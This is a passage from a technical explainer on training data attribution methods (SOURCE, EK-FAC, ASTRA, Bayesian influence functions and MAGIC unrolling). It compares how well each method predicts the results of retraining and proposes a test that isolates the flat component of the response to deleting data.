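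How much of the flat component SOURCE recovers depends on the checkpoints. The main experiments use six checkpoints in three segments. If the two-weight run lasts 3 units of time, with a checkpoint every half unit, averaging the slope of ℓ_k along y over the two checkpoints in each segment gives 0.307, 0.006 and 0.0001. The estimated response along y is therefore 0.31, compared with a true value of 1. For the run that starts at x = 4, the estimate is 1.25 and the true value is 4. SOURCE gets the sign right and distinguishes the two runs, but it misses most of the effect because most of the effect arises before the first checkpoint. Saving more checkpoints early in training would help.

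SOURCE can also produce a flat component when the true response has none. One example is the model with output ab and targets 0 and 2, started at (2, 0), with a long run treated as a single segment. Gradient flow conserves a² − b², so the response to removing the example with target 2 has no flat part. But with exact averages and the Gauss-Newton matrix G as the curvature, SOURCE gives a flat part of length 0.06 and a curved part of length 0.47. This happens because the gradient and the curved direction turn together during training, and SOURCE loses this connection by averaging the gradient and the curvature separately.

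In practice, Bae and colleagues replace the Hessian with the EK-FAC approximation to G, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the factor exp(−τH̄) can only preserve or shrink an earlier displacement. Real training can also amplify a displacement, as it did in around 500 directions of the digit classifier that Belrose and Scherlis studied.

With six checkpoints, SOURCE needs about six times as much compute as influence functions with EK-FAC, because it computes the curvature and the training gradients at each checkpoint. A variant averages the weights within each segment first, which reduces this to about three times as much for three segments.

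### EK-FAC and ASTRA

Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) ignores the curvature between layers and approximates each layer's block of G with two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The second hidden layer of the smallest Concrete network has 4,160 parameters, so its exact block has 17.3 million entries, while the two small matrices have 8,321 in total. EK-FAC uses the eigenvectors of these matrices to approximate those of the whole block, and separately estimates the curvature along each approximate eigenvector.

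This makes the approximation easy to invert, but it assumes that a layer's inputs and its output gradients are independent. Convolutional layers need further assumptions about how values at different positions in an image are related. More data or computing time doesn't remove the errors these assumptions cause. The approximation's overall scale can also be badly wrong. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale without retraining by multiplying training gradients by the real Hessian and then by the approximate inverse, which should return roughly the original gradients if the scale is right.

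*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC as the starting point for a more accurate solver called ASTRA. ASTRA solves (G + λI)·v = ∇m for v, which gives the influence scores v·∇ℓ_k.

1. Start with the EK-FAC solution.
2. Multiply v by G + λI, estimating G from a random batch, and subtract ∇m. What remains is the error.
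3. Multiply the error by the damped EK-FAC inverse and subtract a small fraction of the result from v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. In their experiments, v usually converged within 200 steps.

The EK-FAC inverse enlarges the correction in weakly curved directions, where simpler solvers such as LiSSA can take thousands of steps.

ASTRA converges to the damped influence function, so it improves only the curved part of the response. In a flat direction of G, v can be large, but ∇ℓ_k has no component there, so the direction contributes nothing to the score. EK-FAC's flat directions differ from those of G, so it can give a nonzero contribution in G's flat directions, but this is an approximation error, not an estimate of r_NS. ASTRA can also solve the equations inside SOURCE, and that version includes a flat component.

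Wang and colleagues also tested how much the weakly curved directions matter on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They used EK-FAC to sort directions by curvature, then computed influence scores using only directions above a curvature threshold, which they lowered in tenfold steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. Scores based only on the strongly curved directions were clearly worse at predicting retraining, so the weakly curved directions help to predict the effect of removing data, at least on these two datasets. But the test used damped influence functions, so it doesn't show whether a response left over from earlier in training would also help.

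### The local Bayesian influence function

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They consider weights drawn at random around the trained weights θ*, with probability density proportional to

exp(−Σ ℓ_i(θ) − (γ/2)·‖θ − θ*‖²).

Weights with a low total loss are more likely, and the term with γ, the localisation, keeps the samples close to θ*. Removing example k makes weights with a high ℓ_k more likely than before. If the measurement m also tends to be high at those weights, its average rises. To first order in the weight of the example, the change is the covariance of ℓ_k and m over the samples. (Kreer and colleagues have a minus sign because they describe an increase in the example's weight.)

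To estimate the covariance, they run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added noise) from θ*, with a pull back towards θ* whose strength depends on γ. They record the loss on every training example and query at each sampled set of weights, then compute the covariances.

The localisation limits movement along flat directions. On a quadratic loss, the variance of the samples along a direction with curvature κ is

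1/(Nκ + γ).

γ makes little difference in strongly curved directions, but in flat directions the variance is 1/γ, so the samples typically reach a distance of 1/√γ from θ*. Without the localisation they would spread indefinitely. A short run limits the spread further. With γ = 1 and a step size of 0.0001, for example, the variance along a flat direction reaches only 63% of its final value after 10,000 steps.

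If both ℓ_k and m are linear near θ*, the covariance equals the influence function with damping γ/N, and its flat component is zero. Otherwise, the method can give a response along a flat direction. In the two-weight illustration, the covariance of ℓ_k and y gives a response along y of about 1/(2γ) when N is large. Removing example k widens the valley on the side where y is positive, so more samples fall on that side.

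For γ = 0.5 this response is 1, the correct value for the run that started at x = 2. The run from x = 4 ended at the same weights, so its estimate is also 1, but the true value is 4. No choice of γ gives the correct value for both runs.

Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose γ, and that the usual guarantees for the sampler may not hold for neural networks. But the method has practical advantages. It works for any differentiable architecture, whereas EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. It also has no compute-intensive fitting stage, and a single set of samples gives the influence of every token in the training examples on every token in the queries. They applied it to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The main drawback is that all the chosen training examples and queries must be evaluated at every sample, so the method suits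 small, detailed attributions better than searches through a large dataset.

### Why one retraining run is a noisy standard

Most comparisons with retraining use the linear datamodelling score (LDS). To compute it, you choose random subsets of the training data, retrain on each, and predict each outcome by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes across the subsets, usually averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order.

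Noise from the random seed lowers this correlation. Suppose the effects of different deletions have a standard deviation of 1, and retraining with a new seed adds noise with a standard deviation of 8. Then even a method that predicts every average effect perfectly gets a low correlation unless you average over many seeds.

| Seeds per deletion | Correlation for a perfect method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 |
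| 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 300 | 0.91 |

This resembles the leave-one-out result of Mlodozeniec and colleagues on UCI Concrete, where predictions from unrolled differentiation approached a 90% correlation only with hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement didn't depend on shared initial weights and batches. Noise probably also explains why every method Bae and colleagues tested scored much worse when they removed only one example.

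Removing more data makes the effect larger relative to the noise, but it also makes a first-order prediction less accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom instead remove the noise by fixing the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the original and retrained runs differ only in how the examples are weighted. One run per subset is then enough. They call this single-model attribution because it concerns how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

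How much the flat component counts depends on whether you fix the seed or average over seeds. With a fixed seed, the comparison includes that run's whole flat component. Averaging over seeds cancels the parts that point in different directions in different runs and leaves only the systematic part. You can also get the average effect by averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds, but you can't recover the effect on one model from the average.

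### Scores against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and removed a random 1% of the data at a time. With the seed fixed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instructions using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they again removed 1% of the data, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. For a version of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the score was also close to 1 when they removed little data. MAGIC predicted both the size and the order of the changes. Its scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a derivative describes large changes less well.

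Bae and colleagues used 100 random subsets of the training data for each task, usually containing half of the data, and retrained 5 to 100 times on each subset. When scores came from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions with EK-FAC on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. When scores were averaged over ten models, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9.

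They then tested two situations where the assumptions of influence functions clearly fail. In one, they stopped training after three epochs on data with corrupted labels or targets. In the other, they trained on one dataset and then on another, and attributed the final model's behaviour to the first. SOURCE scored highest in both, and with a single model it typically beat the other methods averaged over ten models. The two-stage result fits the expectation that directions left flat by later training preserve some of the effect of earlier data. But the second stage was finite, so displacement in slightly curved directions could also have survived.

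Wang and colleagues also used 100 subsets, each with half the data, and averaged over several seeds. For GPT-2, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models, ten per subset. Influence functions computed with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 with scores averaged over several models. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged scores gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

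Kreer and colleagues report that the local Bayesian influence function matches the best classical approximations in retraining experiments, and often beats strong ones.

The 0.96 for MAGIC and the 0.6 for ASTRA are not directly comparable, even though both are for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The MAGIC experiment removed 1% of the data and kept the seed fixed, while the ASTRA experiment removed half and predicted an average over seeds.

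### Predicting the whole distribution

Averages over seeds can hide changes in how much the results vary. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore tested whether attribution methods predict the whole distribution of a measurement after retraining. They did this for a Concrete network and an MNIST classifier:

1. Draw 20 random subsets of the training data, each with 10% of the examples removed.
2. Train 50 models with different seeds on each subset, and 50 on the full dataset.
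3. For each of the 50 full-data models, compute the response to removing the missing 10% and add the predicted change to the measurement. This gives 50 predicted outcomes for each subset.
4. Compare the predicted and actual outcomes, ranking the subsets by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance from the full-data distribution.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far you have to move the outcomes in one distribution to turn it into the other, so it responds to changes in both the mean and the spread. For each of the three quantities, the score is the rank correlation across subsets, as in the ordinary LDS.

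A subset's effect on the mean is little help in predicting its effect on the variance here. On Concrete, the subsets with the largest effects on the mean and those with the largest effects on the variance overlapped by only 8%, compared with 10% expected by chance. The overlap between the mean and the Wasserstein distance was 47%. A high ordinary LDS is therefore no evidence that a method can predict changes in variance. Only unrolled differentiation could predict them in these tests.

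The two-weight illustration shows how the flat component can cause such a difference. Suppose half of the runs start at x = 2 and half at x = 4, and we measure y. All the runs end at the same weights, so the variance is zero. To first order, removing example k moves y by 1/N in half of the runs and by 4/N in the others, which creates a standard deviation of 1.5/N. The influence function depends only on the final weights, so it predicts the same change in every run and therefore no variance.

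The variance result is therefore the most suggestive evidence for the flat component in these comparisons, but the unsettled response in slightly curved directions could also explain it.

### Isolating the flat component

Unlike an influence function, unrolling includes the flat component, accounts for unfinished training, and uses the exact curvature at every step. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 in the MAGIC experiment. The ASTRA result suggests that poor curvature estimates explain a good part of it, since a better solver raised the score for the same architecture from 0.25 to 0.6 without adding a flat component. Comparing SOURCE with influence functions, using ASTRA for both, would rule out the solver as an explanation, but not unfinished training.

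A direct test would remove only the flat component, which takes fairly little compute in reverse mode. The test would split the query gradient ∇m at the final weights into a curved part and a flat part, using one of the projections described earlier, and run the backward pass once from each part. The pass is linear in its starting vector, so the two sets of scores add up to the full unrolled scores. The pass that starts from the flat part gives ∇m·r_NS for every training example.

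You can then compare four predictions with the same retraining runs:

| Prediction | Compare with | Difference due to |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function from an accurate solver | Curved part of the unrolled response | Unfinished training and remaining solver error |
| Curved part of the unrolled response | Full unrolled response | Flat component |
| Influence function from an accurate solver | The same plus the flat component | Flat component |

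The comparison should include queries unlike the training data, for which the flat part of ∇m is likely to be larger, and should test several cutoffs between flat and curved directions. It should also report the error in the size of the predicted changes, because the LDS does not measure scale. Shuffling the flat contributions between training examples would be a useful control. If the flat component predicts the effect of deletion, the shuffled version should not improve the score.

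For a network with millions of weights, this takes one projection and two backward passes per query, in addition to the retraining. Wang and colleagues' projection test is similar in design, but it splits a damped influence function, which has no flat component to remove.

The last table compares the methods as they stand. "Settled value" means the value that the influence function gives, ∇ℓ_k divided by the curvature.

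| Method | Curved directions | Slightly curved directions | Flat directions | Main cost | Evidence from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling, forward mode | Exact | Exact for the actual run | Included | About one more training run per example or group | Concrete: almost 90% correlation for single deletions with hundreds of seeds; only method to predict variance changes |
| Unrolling, reverse mode (MAGIC) | Exact | Exact for the actual run | Included | 3–5 training runs per query | LDS 0.96 (ResNet-9) and 0.97 (Gemma-2B); 1% removed, seed fixed |
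| SOURCE | Close to settled value | Partly settled, with earlier effects kept | Approximate | About 6 times influence functions with EK-FAC | Usually above EK-FAC; half removed, 5–100 seeds |
| Influence function, EK-FAC | Approximate settled value | Depends on damping | Left out, apart from approximation errors | One curvature fit, then training gradients | LDS 0.25 (ResNet-9, averaged over models); half removed |
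| Influence function, ASTRA | Accurate settled value | Depends on damping | Left out | EK-FAC plus a few hundred solver steps per query | LDS 0.6 (ResNet-9, averaged over models); half removed |
| Local Bayesian influence function | Close to settled value | Depends on localisation | Some movement, unrelated to the training path | Evaluating all chosen examples at every sample | On a par with the best classical approximations, according to Kreer and colleagues |
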